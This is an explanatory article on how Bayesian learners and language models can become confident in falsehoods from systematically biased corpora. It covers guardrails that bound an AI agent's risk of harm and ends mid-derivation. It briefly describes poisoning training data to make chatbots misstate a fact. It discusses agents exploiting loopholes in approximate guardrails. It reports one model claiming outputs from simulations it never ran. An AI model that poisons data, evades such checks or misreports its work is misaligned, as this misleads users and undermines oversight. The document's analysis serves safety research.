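# Systematically biased corpora and the limits of Bayesian learners that trust their evidence

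## Bayesian learning and the ways a text corpus can mislead it

Bayesian learning uses the rules of probability to draw conclusions from data. The learner starts with a set of theories, gives each one a probability, and raises or lowers those probabilities according to how well each theory predicted the data. A theory here is any hypothesis that assigns a probability to every possible set of observations. It can be as small as a guess at a coin's bias or as large as an account of how a library came to contain the sentences it does.

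Bayesian learning has no step that checks whether the data are reliable. If the errors in a corpus (the body of text or other records a learner trains on) all point the same way, the learner can calculate correctly and still become almost certain of something false. This matters for AI safety because, under some designs, people would trust a system because it approximates the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities of theories given the data. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues make such a case for their Scientist AI, a predictor with no goals of its own, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), but they require data that nobody has adversarially curated and grant that the posterior can be mistaken.

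### Bayes' rule in odds form

An invented town's records disagree about whether its bridge opened in 1931 or 1932. A learner considers two theories, one for each year. Under both theories, each record independently has a 0.9 probability of giving the right year and a 0.1 probability of giving the other. Before reading the records, the learner gives 1931 a probability of 0.8, perhaps because the building contract named that year, and 1932 a probability of 0.2. These starting probabilities, called the prior, are equivalent to odds of 4 to 1 for 1931.

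The learner now reads an old newspaper that gives 1932. The likelihood of a theory is the probability it gave to the data that in fact turned up, so the 1931 theory has a likelihood of 0.1 and the 1932 theory a likelihood of 0.9. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, 1 to 9, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it:

$$\frac{P(1931 \mid \text{record})}{P(1932 \mid \text{record})} = \frac{P(1931)}{P(1932)} \times \frac{P(\text{record} \mid 1931)}{P(\text{record} \mid 1932)} = \frac{4}{1} \times \frac{1}{9} = \frac{4}{9}$$

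Odds of 4 to 9 mean that 1931 has a posterior probability of 4/13, or about 0.31. This posterior is the prior for the next record. If that record also gives 1932, the odds fall to 4 to 81 and the probability of 1931 drops below 5%.

To predict something new, the learner averages the predictions of all its theories, weighting each by its posterior. Statisticians call the result the posterior predictive distribution. After the first newspaper, the probability that another record will give 1932 is 4/13 × 0.1 + 9/13 × 0.9, about 0.65.

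In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) base a theory's prior on its simplicity, so the prior shrinks exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down. If each extra bit halves the prior, a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out about a thousand times less probable. The nine-in-ten figure in the bridge example is also an assumption, built into the theories rather than learned from the newspaper. Updating will never correct it unless the set of theories includes one with a different figure.

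### What next-token training fits

Language models learn from a corpus by a procedure that looks different from Bayesian updating. At each point in the training text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss.

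Minimising that average amounts to matching the distribution of the text. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) show that the log-loss objective differs only by a constant from the KL divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, between the distribution that produced the training sequences and the model's own. The formula has no term for whether a sequence is true. Suppose the bridge opened in 1931, but 70% of the sentences in a corpus that date it give 1932, and nothing else in those sentences indicates which are right. The best possible prediction is then 0.7 for 1932 and 0.3 for 1931, with an average log loss of 0.88 bits. A model that put 99% on 1931 and 1% on 1932 would average 4.66 bits, and training would push it back toward the wrong year. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues likewise distinguish modelling the world from modelling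 human language.

Suppose we generate each training sequence by drawing a hidden task from a prior and then producing observations that depend on it. The predictor with the lowest possible log loss is then exactly the Bayesian posterior predictive for that prior. A real network only approximates this predictor, since the result assumes unlimited data, enough capacity and perfect optimisation, but the approximation can be close. Aswadi and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on sequences of simulated coin flips, with the coin's bias drawn uniformly at random for each sequence. They then gave it 5 ones and 27 zeros, let it continue the sequence many times, and used the continuations to infer its implied distribution over the coin's bias. This distribution was close to the exact posterior.

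This does not establish that a language model holds a posterior about the world. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, a 2026 paper on Hume and causal learning, notes that approximating posterior prediction in controlled tasks does not turn gradient training into Bayesian updating over the network's weights. Most of the experimental evidence concerns how a trained model uses the text in its prompt, which is a narrower question than what it absorbed from its corpus. The bridge calculation uses only the loss, so it does not depend on the outcome of that debate.

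### Are language models approximately Bayesian?

The debate began with in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Given a prompt that pairs Einstein with German and Gandhi with Indian, for instance, GPT-3 completes a sentence about Marie Curie with "Polish". *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the model in effect infers a hidden concept shared by the examples. In this theory, each training document comes from one concept, and the prediction is an average over concepts weighted by their posterior probability given the prompt. The paper proves that the prediction error becomes optimal as examples accumulate, provided the right concept differs enough from the alternatives. The proof also assumes that documents come from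 a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple random processes with unseen states) and that the true concept is among those under consideration. Both are strong assumptions, and a slanted corpus is likely to violate the second.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested language models for the martingale property, which every Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. If such a learner generates more data points from its own predictions and then conditions on them, its forecast should stay the same on average, because it has learned nothing new. They tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models on coin flips, numbers from a bell curve, and a toy diagnosis task in words. After observing 50 flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more frequent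 when they generated 100. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on the bell-curve data, as did both models tested on the diagnosis task. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

This has held up as a verdict on exact Bayesian inference. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept it in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* and measure how much the departures from exact inference increase log loss. A model that changes its forecast when someone shuffles the examples cannot be an exact Bayesian, but its extra log loss compared with one may still be tiny. They first mixed the models' probabilities with a uniform guess weighted at 1%. After 256 coin flips, the excess was 0.020 bits per prediction for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 bits for one with 14 billion. The models' forecasts were also closer to the Bayesian forecasts than to the observed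 frequencies, most clearly when there were few examples.

Ordinary language is harder to test than coin flips because, as Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) point out in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, nobody has the true posterior to compare with. Researchers therefore usually check a model against itself. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) did this with the odds form of Bayes' rule. For example, they took the probabilities a model gave to Shakespeare and to Jane Austen as a favourite author, added a sentence about liking social observers, and compared the shift in the odds with the likelihood ratio implied by the model's own probabilities for that sentence. Larger models were more consistent, but all of them updated too little. In the largest Qwen model tested, with nearly 15 billion parameters, the log odds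 shifted on average by about half as much as Bayes' rule required.

Fine-tuning can bring a language model closer to an ideal Bayesian learner. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied versions of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that recommended flights to a user with unknown preferences. The pretrained model agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant about a third of the time, as expected by chance. Fine-tuning on the user's true choices raised agreement to 69%, and fine-tuning on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, raised it to 84%.

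The largest recent change comes from models that reason at length before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight classes of protein, gave each model the prior and the exact likelihoods, and asked for the posterior after each of up to six experiments. Without reasoning, all five open models tested drifted far from the right answer, and their success at identifying the protein fell at least 30% short of the Bayesian benchmark. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior, and their remaining errors were arithmetic slips. In a harder version with no closed-form answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the output of simulations it had not run. Given a Python environment, it wrote a real simulation and matched the benchmark. The researchers also asked models related forecasting questions in separate conversations.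 For almost every combination of model and basic probability rule, the answers broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios, so a model may have no single stable set of beliefs to call its posterior.

Language models are not exact Bayesians, but some approximate Bayesian prediction well on simple tasks, and recent ones can compute a posterior when given the likelihoods. With a biased corpus, the difficulty is getting the right likelihoods, because a model that calculates correctly from wrong likelihoods will still get a wrong posterior.

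In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) show that a network can closely reproduce a Bayesian error. They trained small transformers on long sequences of symbols from a 64-symbol alphabet. Each symbol stood for a pair of values that evolved independently of each other. At test time they secretly shuffled the symbols' labels. Under the old labels, the two values were no longer independent, so no theory available to the matching Bayesian predictor described the data, a problem statisticians call misspecification. In one setting, they calculated in advance that this predictor would keep losing 2.237 bits per symbol compared with a predictor given the true process, however long the sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the Bayesian predictor was losing 2.299 bits per symbol and the transformer 2.309, and more data of the same kind would not have helped either of them.

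### Random noise and systematic bias

Random errors in a corpus are much less of a threat. Suppose the bridge opened in 1931, and each of 100 records independently has a 10% chance of giving 1932 instead. About 90 records will give 1931 and about 10 will give 1932, with a typical variation of three either way. The 10 wrong records cancel 10 of the right ones, and each of the remaining 80 multiplies the odds in favour of 1931 by 9, for a total factor of about 10<sup>76</sup>. The learner doesn't need to know the true error rate. If it assumed 1%, it would still favour 1931, because right records outnumber wrong ones and each record carries the same weight.

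Systematic bias is error that points the same way across many records, so adding more records does not average it out. It can enter a corpus in at least three ways.

**Coordinated falsehood** occurs when people agree to spread the same untrue claim, usually to human readers. For example, a tourist board that wants to celebrate the bridge's centenary in 2032 might persuade ten local websites to date the bridge to 1932. The learner starts with odds of 4 to 1 for the true year. If it treats the ten pages as independent, it multiplies those odds by 1/9 for each page and ends up giving the true year a probability of about one in 870 million.

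**Deliberate poisoning** means placing records in a training set to change what the trained model does or says. A prankster who wants chatbots to misdate the bridge could post pages that date it to 1932 on sites that AI companies are likely to collect. The pages could work even if no person read them.

**Errors inherited by copying** don't require bad intent. A clerk mistypes the year in a register, an encyclopedia takes its date from the register, and twelve guidebooks take theirs from the encyclopedia. The corpus now holds fourteen records of the wrong year, all from one mistake. Copying can also spread deliberate falsehoods, as when an honest guidebook repeats a date that the tourist board planted.

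In each case the theories' assumption of independent errors is false, and the learner goes wrong by multiplying its odds by 1/9 for every record. Once the register gives 1932, a faithful copy will too, whether the bridge opened in 1931 or 1932, so the likelihood ratio for the copy should be about 1. A learner that knew who had copied whom would update once, for the register, to odds of 4 to 9, and the thirteen copies would not change those odds.

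## How likelihood eliminates theories, and when it eliminates the true one

In the bridge example, each record that gave 1932 multiplied the learner's odds on that wrong year by the same factor, so the odds grew exponentially. The odds between any two theories shift this way when one predicts the corpus better on average. Culling happens when a theory loses nearly all its posterior probability to a rival that predicts the data better. The speed of culling depends on the mix of statements in the corpus, whether or not those statements are true.

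### The rate of culling

Suppose the records $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are independent draws from a distribution $P$. This is the distribution of the corpus, so it gives each kind of record the share it actually has there, errors included. A record $x$ has probability $A(x)$ under theory $A$ and $B(x)$ under theory $B$. Taking logarithms turns the repeated multiplication of odds into a sum:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{\Pr(B \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \log\frac{\Pr(A)}{\Pr(B)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{A(x_i)}{B(x_i)}$$

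Now divide both sides by $n$. The prior's term is fixed, so its contribution shrinks towards zero as the corpus grows. By the law of large numbers, the average of the other terms approaches its expected value under $P$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{\Pr(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{\Pr(B \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} \;\longrightarrow\; D(P\,\|\,B) - D(P\,\|\,A), \qquad D(P\,\|\,A) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{A(x)}$$

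$D(P\,\|\,A)$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the corpus and theory $A$. It equals the extra log loss per record from predicting with $A$ when the records come from $P$. It is zero if $A$ matches $P$ exactly and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

Take the corpus in which 70% of the sentences that date the bridge give 1932, and treat those sentences as independent. The theory that the bridge opened in 1932 and that 90% of records are right has a divergence of 0.154 nats from this corpus, while the corresponding theory for 1931 has a divergence of 1.033 nats. The gap is 0.879 nats, so a typical record multiplies the odds of 1932 over 1931 by 2.4, and 100 records multiply them by about 10<sup>38</sup>.

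A prior can only delay this, unless it gives the better-fitting theory a probability of exactly zero. If the 1932 theory started out a thousand times less probable, it would catch up after about eight records. The theory that survives is the one that fits the corpus best. That will be the true theory if the corpus is a fair sample of the world, or if the theories allow for the kind of errors it contains.

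### A thousand statements about a false claim

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements about a false claim, of which 550 assert it and 450 deny it. The learner assumes that the statements come from independent sources, each right 80% of the time. It compares the theory that the claim is true with the theory that it is false.

Each assertion multiplies the odds for the claim by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each denial divides them by 4. The 450 denials cancel 450 of the assertions, leaving a net 100. The odds grow by a factor of 4<sup>100</sup>, about 1.6 × 10<sup>60</sup>, so the log odds rise by 138.6 nats. The divergences give the same total. They are 0.297 nats per record for the theory that the claim is false and 0.159 for the theory that it is true, a gap of 0.1386 nats per record, or 138.6 nats over 1,000 records.

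No ordinary prior outweighs this. Ten more assertions than denials multiply the odds by 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, so a split of 505 to 495 is enough to overcome a prior of a million to one against the claim. The learner becomes more confident as the corpus grows, even if the sources stay as divided as before. With 10,000 statements and the same 55% majority, the factor would be about 10<sup>602</sup>.

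*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows that data from a fair coin can, by chance, strongly convince a learner with these same two theories of one of them, although both are equally bad. In 1,000 fair flips, the numbers of heads and tails differ by 32 or more about a third of the time. A difference of 32 is still a nearly even split, but it gives odds of about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> for one theory over the other.

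The winning theory in the 550-to-450 corpus describes the data very poorly. If the claim were true and the sources were as reliable as the learner assumes, about 800 statements would assert it, with a standard deviation of 12.6. If it were false, about 200 would. The table compares these two theories with a third that the learner never considered, in which the claim is false but each statement still has a 55% chance of asserting it.

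| Theory | Expected assertions | Distance of 550 from the expected number | Probability of exactly 550 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true, sources right 80% of the time | 800 | 20 standard deviations | 3 × 10<sup>−71</sup> |
| Claim false, sources right 80% of the time | 200 | 28 standard deviations | 2 × 10<sup>−131</sup> |
| Claim false, 55% of statements assert it | 550 | 0 | 0.025 |

The odds of 10<sup>60</sup> are the ratio of two extremely small numbers. Neither the ratio nor the posterior shows how small they are, because the learner rescales the probabilities of its theories to add up to one. If the third theory had been in the set, the evidence would have raised its odds relative to the winner by a factor of about 10<sup>69</sup>. The learner ruled out the true answer because it considered that answer only in combination with a false assumption about the sources.

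### When no theory in the set is correct

In 1965, Lorraine Schwartz gave general conditions under which a posterior concentrates on the true distribution when the prior covers it. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, dropped the assumption that the set of theories contains the truth. Berk proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior still concentrates on a limited set of theories. This set can contain more than one theory, and it depends on the theories available and the actual distribution of the data.

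Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, identify the surviving theories as those with the smallest KL divergence from the data. They also show that the combined probability of theories clearly worse than the best shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by the gap in divergence. In one of their examples, a learner observes a fair coin but allows only 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as possible chances of heads. The learner becomes certain of 0.6, the closest of the four.

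If the only options are 0.25 and 0.75, they fit a fair coin equally well. The log odds then wander with no tendency in either direction, and the learner swings forever between near-certainty of one value and near-certainty of the other. This non-convergence goes back to Berk. It is a special case, since any lasting imbalance in the coin would break the tie, but it shows that a learner can be strongly confident at one moment without having settled.

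QuantEcon's *Incorrect Models*, an online lecture, describes a case closer to a corpus of mixed quality. Each data point comes from one of two distributions, chosen at random each time. One learner assumes that all the data come from the same distribution. Its posterior settles on whichever distribution is closer to the mixture, and its forecasts stay wrong. A second learner knows that the data are mixed and only has to learn the proportions.

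These examples involve a handful of theories. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the result to sets of theories too large to describe with a finite list of numbers, such as all the curves that might relate two quantities. The posterior still gathers around the theory closest to the data, even though it is not the true one, under two main conditions. The prior must place enough probability near that theory, and the set of theories must not be too complex for the amount of data available.

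They also show that a wrong assumption can be harmless. A learner fitting a curve to scattered points can recover the right curve even if it wrongly assumes that the scatter is normally distributed, because the scatter still averages out around the true curve. Systematic bias does harm because it changes which theory is closest. If every measurement were too high by the same amount, the closest curve would be too high as well, and more measurements would make the learner more confident in it.

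Real text also violates the derivation's assumption that records are independent. In *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, Shalizi (2009) gives sufficient conditions for the posterior to converge when every theory is wrong and the data depend on one another in complicated ways. Dependence alone therefore does not necessarily prevent a learner from settling on an answer, but a learner that ignores copying between sources will miscalculate how quickly the evidence eliminates theories.

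The rule that the closest theory wins also has exceptions, even for independent data. Grünwald and van Ommen call the rule folk wisdom, and proving it requires much stronger conditions than proving that a learner finds the true theory in a set that contains it. In one of their experiments, about half of 100 data points lay exactly at zero and the rest scattered around zero. The learner assumed equal scatter everywhere and averaged over polynomials with up to 50 terms beyond the constant. A flat line was the best theory available, but the posterior produced a wildly bending curve.

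This happens because the learner averages the theories' predictions. A mixture of several bad curves can assign the data a higher probability than the best single curve does, because the mixture has a shape that no single theory in the set has. The learner then does well on log loss but estimates the curve badly. In a related experiment, its squared error over the first 100 points was about three times that of the best theory. Grünwald and van Ommen fixed this by giving the data less weight than Bayes' rule does. With a biased corpus, this exception means that the learner may fail to find even the theory closest to what the corpus contains.

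### Checking whether the surviving theory fits

Posterior odds compare theories only with one another, so a separate test is needed to establish whether any of them describes the data. The standard test is the posterior predictive check. A statistician draws a theory from the posterior, uses it to simulate a data set as large as the real one, and computes a summary of the simulated data. After repeating this many times, the statistician compares the simulated summaries with the same summary of the real data. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) presents these checks as the part of Bayesian practice that resembles attempted falsification, in the tradition of Karl Popper.

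The comparison often takes the form of a p-value, as in *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)* (2024):

$$p = \Pr\big(T(\tilde{y}, \theta) \ge T(y, \theta) \mid y\big)$$

Here $y$ is the real data, $\tilde{y}$ a simulated data set, $\theta$ the theory that generated it, and $T$ the chosen summary. A value close to 0 or 1 means the real data look unlike what the surviving theories produce.

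In the example with 1,000 statements, let $T$ be the number of assertions. Nearly all the posterior probability is on the theory that the claim is true, so almost every simulated corpus has between 760 and 840 assertions. The real corpus has 550. The p-value is so close to 1 that no feasible number of simulations would produce a corpus with 550 assertions or fewer. Running this check would show that the learner's odds of 10<sup>60</sup> are unreliable.

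The check would not reveal what had gone wrong. Sources might be less reliable than the learner assumed, a campaign might have supplied some of the assertions, or people might have meant different things by an ambiguous claim. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) makes the general point that a failed check may give a statistician little guidance on building a better model.

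The result also depends on which summary of the data the learner checks. A second corpus of 1,000 statements might contain 800 that assert the false claim, exactly as many as the learner expects for a true one, so it would pass a check on the total. But suppose 600 of the statements come from one network of websites and all assert the claim, while the other 400 come from unconnected sources and split evenly. Checking each group separately would expose the problem, because the learner's theory predicts about 480 assertions in the first group and 320 in the second. The actual counts, 600 and 200, are about 12 and 15 standard deviations away from those predictions.

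*Bayesian Workflow* (2020) recommends checks of this kind, especially on groupings that the model leaves out. It says there is no general rule for choosing checks, and advises looking for "severe tests", which are likely to fail if the model would mislead on the questions that matter most. Choosing such tests for a text corpus requires already suspecting which groups might differ, such as publishers, dates or languages. If a campaign had varied its wording and brought the share of assertions to 80% in every group that anyone thought to examine, the learner would pass the checks and still be wrong.

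A pass is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the surviving theories were already fitted to the data used to test them. Posterior predictive p-values therefore tend to cluster around 0.5, and moderate misfits can go unnoticed. The effect is strong when theories have adjustable parts. If the learner in the first corpus could adjust the assumed reliability of its sources, it would choose 55%, simulate corpora with about 550 assertions, and pass the check on the total. It would also lose its certainty about the claim, because of its theories rather than a lack of data.

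### When learners with different priors converge

A common reply to worries about priors is that enough shared evidence will bring any two reasonable learners together. The classic result behind it is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets out its statement and proof. Two learners see the same endless stream of data, and neither gives zero probability to any event that the other considers possible. Each must then be certain that their forecasts will merge:

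$$\sup_{E}\,\big|P_1(E \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - P_2(E \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\big| \;\longrightarrow\; 0$$

The left-hand side is the largest disagreement between the learners about any event $E$ in the rest of the stream. Since $E$ can be anything that could happen there, the learners come to agree about the whole future, not just the next record.

In the lecture's simulation, one learner starts out expecting a coin to land heads 11% of the time and the other expects 89%. The coin's true rate is 65%. After 600 flips their forecasts for the next flip are about 0.64 and 0.65. Their largest disagreement about the whole future has fallen more slowly, from 0.99 to 0.23. (Strictly, a different theorem covers this run, because both learners spread their priors smoothly and so gave zero probability to a long-run rate of exactly 65%.)

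The condition on zero probabilities is essential. If one learner is certain that the rate is 30% and the other is certain that it is 75%, no number of flips will change either belief. Nielsen and Stewart study a somewhat weaker condition in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. Under that condition, a learner must be certain that the two learners will either reach consensus or polarise, but it can no longer rule out polarisation.

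They also identify exactly when one piece of evidence drives two learners further apart on a claim. Its likelihood ratio must be below 1 for the learner who already gives the claim less probability and above 1 for the other. If both start with the same probability, either may be the one who moves down. Different levels of trust in a source can produce this pattern. Suppose one reader thinks a newspaper is right about a certain topic 80% of the time, and another thinks it is right only 20% of the time because it misleads on purpose. Each article asserting a claim on that topic multiplies the first reader's odds by 4 and divides the second reader's by 4.

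Suppose both readers start by giving the claim a probability of one half. Before reading anything, they agree on the probability of every possible sequence of articles, so the Blackwell-Dubins condition holds and their forecasts match. If 80% of the articles assert the claim, the first reader becomes certain that it is true and the second that it is false, yet both predict that 80% of future articles will assert it. The theorem guarantees agreement about future records even when the readers completely disagree about the facts behind them.

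Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) build their analysis in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* on this distinction. They also criticise the usual assumption that learners know how reliable their signals are. Learners modelled this way attribute to chance any result their theories cannot explain, however large the sample, as the learner with 550 assertions did.

### Theories that predict the same records

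The two readers disagree about a question that their data cannot settle. Suppose that under one theory, a claim is true, sources report it honestly, and any given statement has an 80% chance of asserting it. Under a rival theory, the claim is false, sources misreport it, and any given statement still has an 80% chance of asserting it. The theories are observationally equivalent because every possible corpus has the same probability under both, so the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever the learner reads. A learner that starts with odds of 4 to 1 between them will still have those odds after a million records.

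In the 1,000-statement example, the learner had no accurate theory of its sources and became certain of a falsehood. Observational equivalence is a different failure, which can occur even when the true theory is in the set and the learner predicts the corpus perfectly. The evidence never makes the true theory more probable relative to its equivalent. A posterior predictive check cannot distinguish the two theories, since both pass any check that either one passes.

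*Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes how likelihood eliminates theories of cause and effect. Under standard conditions, the posterior concentrates on the class of theories that match the distribution of the observations. Theories in that class have identical likelihoods, so each keeps a share of the posterior proportional to its prior. Likelihood therefore eliminates whole classes, never individual theories within one. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states the principle for theories with two parts, only one of which affects the probability of the data. Once the learner knows that part, the data add nothing to the prior's information about the other.

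A prior based on simplicity will usually favour the theory that sources are honest, because describing misreporting takes extra bits. If it takes 20 more, the honest theory starts out ahead by about a million to one. This is a sensible default, and it stops a learner from imagining a conspiracy behind every uncontested fact. But when sources have consistently misreported something, the same odds favour the false theory, and more text of the same kind will not reduce them.

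Uncertainty about reliability produces a less extreme version. Return to the 550 assertions and 450 denials, and suppose the learner does not know how often sources are right. "True, with sources right 55% of the time" now predicts exactly the same records as "false, with sources right 45% of the time". Let $f(r)$ be the learner's prior density for reliability $r$, the same whether or not the claim is true. If 55% of statements go on asserting the claim as the corpus grows, the posterior odds approach a finite limit:

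$$\frac{\Pr(\text{true} \mid \text{records})}{\Pr(\text{false} \mid \text{records})} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\Pr(\text{true})}{\Pr(\text{false})} \times \frac{f(0.55)}{f(0.45)}$$

If the learner began with even odds on the claim and thought a reliability of 55% three times as plausible as 45%, it ends with odds of 3 to 1. The same statements gave odds of 10<sup>60</sup> to 1 when it assumed 80% reliability, so nearly all of that certainty came from the assumption. *The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (2026) finds similar behaviour for two causal structures that observations cannot distinguish. Their probabilities need not settle at one half each, and the values they settle at depend on the priors over each structure's parameters.

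More evidence for a claim can lower its probability when the reliability of that evidence is in doubt. Acemoglu and colleagues discuss an example in which inspectors look for radioactive residue as a sign of a secret nuclear weapons programme. Residue at three sites would seem close to conclusive, but finding it everywhere in the country would suggest that the instruments were faulty or were reacting to something else. Similarly, a very one-sided corpus might lead a learner to suspect its sources, provided its theories allow for errors that many sources share.

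Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that slight uncertainty about how reliable signals are can cause lasting disagreement. They take any standard model in which learners know the reliability of their signals, and construct versions with vanishingly little uncertainty about it in which two learners still end up significantly apart. Each learner is nearly certain that it will learn the truth, and also nearly certain that the two of them will continue to disagree. The result depends on how the learners treat improbable levels of reliability. In one family of examples, disagreement persists when the probability of extreme levels falls off slowly and disappears when it falls off fast.

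A record can separate the two theories only if they give it different probabilities. A dated photograph of the bridge's opening ceremony would count against the theory that newspapers misreported the year, but a broader theory in which someone also forged photographs would still fit it. The same problem arises for a learner that sees only reports of harm, because a theory that predicts the harm itself and one that predicts what people will record about it can fit those reports equally well.

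## Safety bounds computed from the theories that keep high probability

A learner that cannot tell which of several theories is right can still calculate how dangerous an action would be under each. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use this idea to build a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks those that are too risky. They prove that its risk estimate will probably never fall below the true risk. The proof assumes that the true theory is in the set of theories, has some prior probability, and generated the data, but slanted records violate the last assumption.

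In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed three uses for Scientist AI: checking agents' actions, speeding up science, and helping researchers build more advanced AI safely.

### Averages and worst cases

Harm in this set-up is a yes-or-no event, and each theory assigns it a probability for each pair of situation and proposed action. The guardrail turns these probabilities into one estimate and compares it with a limit. Bengio and colleagues liken the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. The committee's highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as that person's, whereas a majority vote could overrule them. The guardrail also takes each theory's posterior into account, because some theories are less credible than others.

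Suppose an agent runs a town's water network and proposes to raise the pressure in an old pipe. The guardrail allows at most a 5% chance of a burst and uses three theories.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of a burst | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pipe is sound | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| The pipe is worn | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| The pipe is corroded | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.003 |

The products add up to 0.0048, which is the posterior predictive probability of a burst. A guardrail that used this average would allow the action, even though the chance of a burst is 30% if the pipe is corroded.

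### Independent data

For independent records, the paper proposes using the harm estimate of the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. In the table, the corroded-pipe theory has the largest product, so the estimate is 0.3 and the guardrail blocks the action.

By Proposition 3.3, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm after some number of records $N$. The proof relies on Joseph Doob's theorem that the posterior of the true theory approaches 1 as independent records accumulate, so the true theory eventually becomes more probable than any other. A rival can then have a larger product of posterior and harm estimate only if its harm estimate is higher, so choosing the rival overestimates the probability of harm.

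The proposition gives no value for $N$, and the rule can fail before $N$ is reached. If the corroded-pipe theory were true but had a posterior of only 0.001, its product would be 0.0003. The estimate would then come from one of the other theories and would be at most 1%.

### Dependent data and Proposition 4.5

An agent's data are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it observes next. The true theory may then never become the most probable one, so the paper uses a rule that only needs it to stay reasonably probable. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. With $i^n$ for the theory in $n$th place and $Z_{1:t}$ for the first $t$ observations, the set is

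$$I^{\alpha}_{Z_{1:t}} = \Big\{\, i^n : P(i^n \mid Z_{1:t}) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(i^m \mid Z_{1:t}) \Big\}$$

The guardrail's estimate is the highest harm probability under any theory in this set. In the pipe example, $\alpha = 0.0004$ keeps all three theories and gives an estimate of 0.3, whereas $\alpha = 0.05$ drops the corroded-pipe theory and gives 0.01.

Proposition 4.5 states when this estimate is safe. Let $i^*$ be the index of the true theory, $P(i^*)$ its prior, and $x_t$ the context, meaning the situation and the proposed action. Write $h_i(x_t)$ for the probability that theory $i$ gives to harm ($H_t = 1$) in that context after the first $t$ observations. The guardrail's designer picks a tolerable chance of failure, $\delta$, and sets $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$. The following inequality then has a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of holding at every time step and in every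 context:

$$h_{i^*}(x_t) \;\le\; \max_{i \in I^{\alpha}_{Z_{1:t}}} h_i(x_t)$$

The bound covers every time step and every possible action at once, so an agent could not defeat it by proposing one action after another until an estimate came out too low. The bound applies to exact posteriors, but Bengio and colleagues expect real systems to approximate them with neural networks. They list stopping an agent from finding loopholes in the approximation as an open problem.

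The paper also proves a weaker bound that needs no set of theories. This bound is the largest product of posterior and harm probability, divided by $\delta P(i^*)$. With $P(i^*) = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the corroded pipe's product of 0.003 gives a bound of 6, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

### Why the true theory's posterior rarely falls far

If the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior, $W_t = 1/P(i^* \mid Z_{1:t})$, does not increase on average. Proposition 4.5 follows from this.

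In the bridge example, suppose the bridge opened in 1931 and the learner starts with even odds between 1931 and 1932, so $W = 2$. With probability 0.9 the next record gives 1931, the posterior of 1931 rises to 0.9, and $W$ falls to 1.11. With probability 0.1 the record gives 1932, the posterior of 1931 falls to 0.1, and $W$ rises to 10. The expected value of $W$ after the record is 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10, which is still 2, because misleading records raise $W$ a lot but are correspondingly rare under the true theory.

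The general proof is short when each observation $z$ has a limited number of possible values. Let $P_j(z)$ be the probability of $z$ under theory $j$, and let every probability depend on the data so far. By Bayes' rule,

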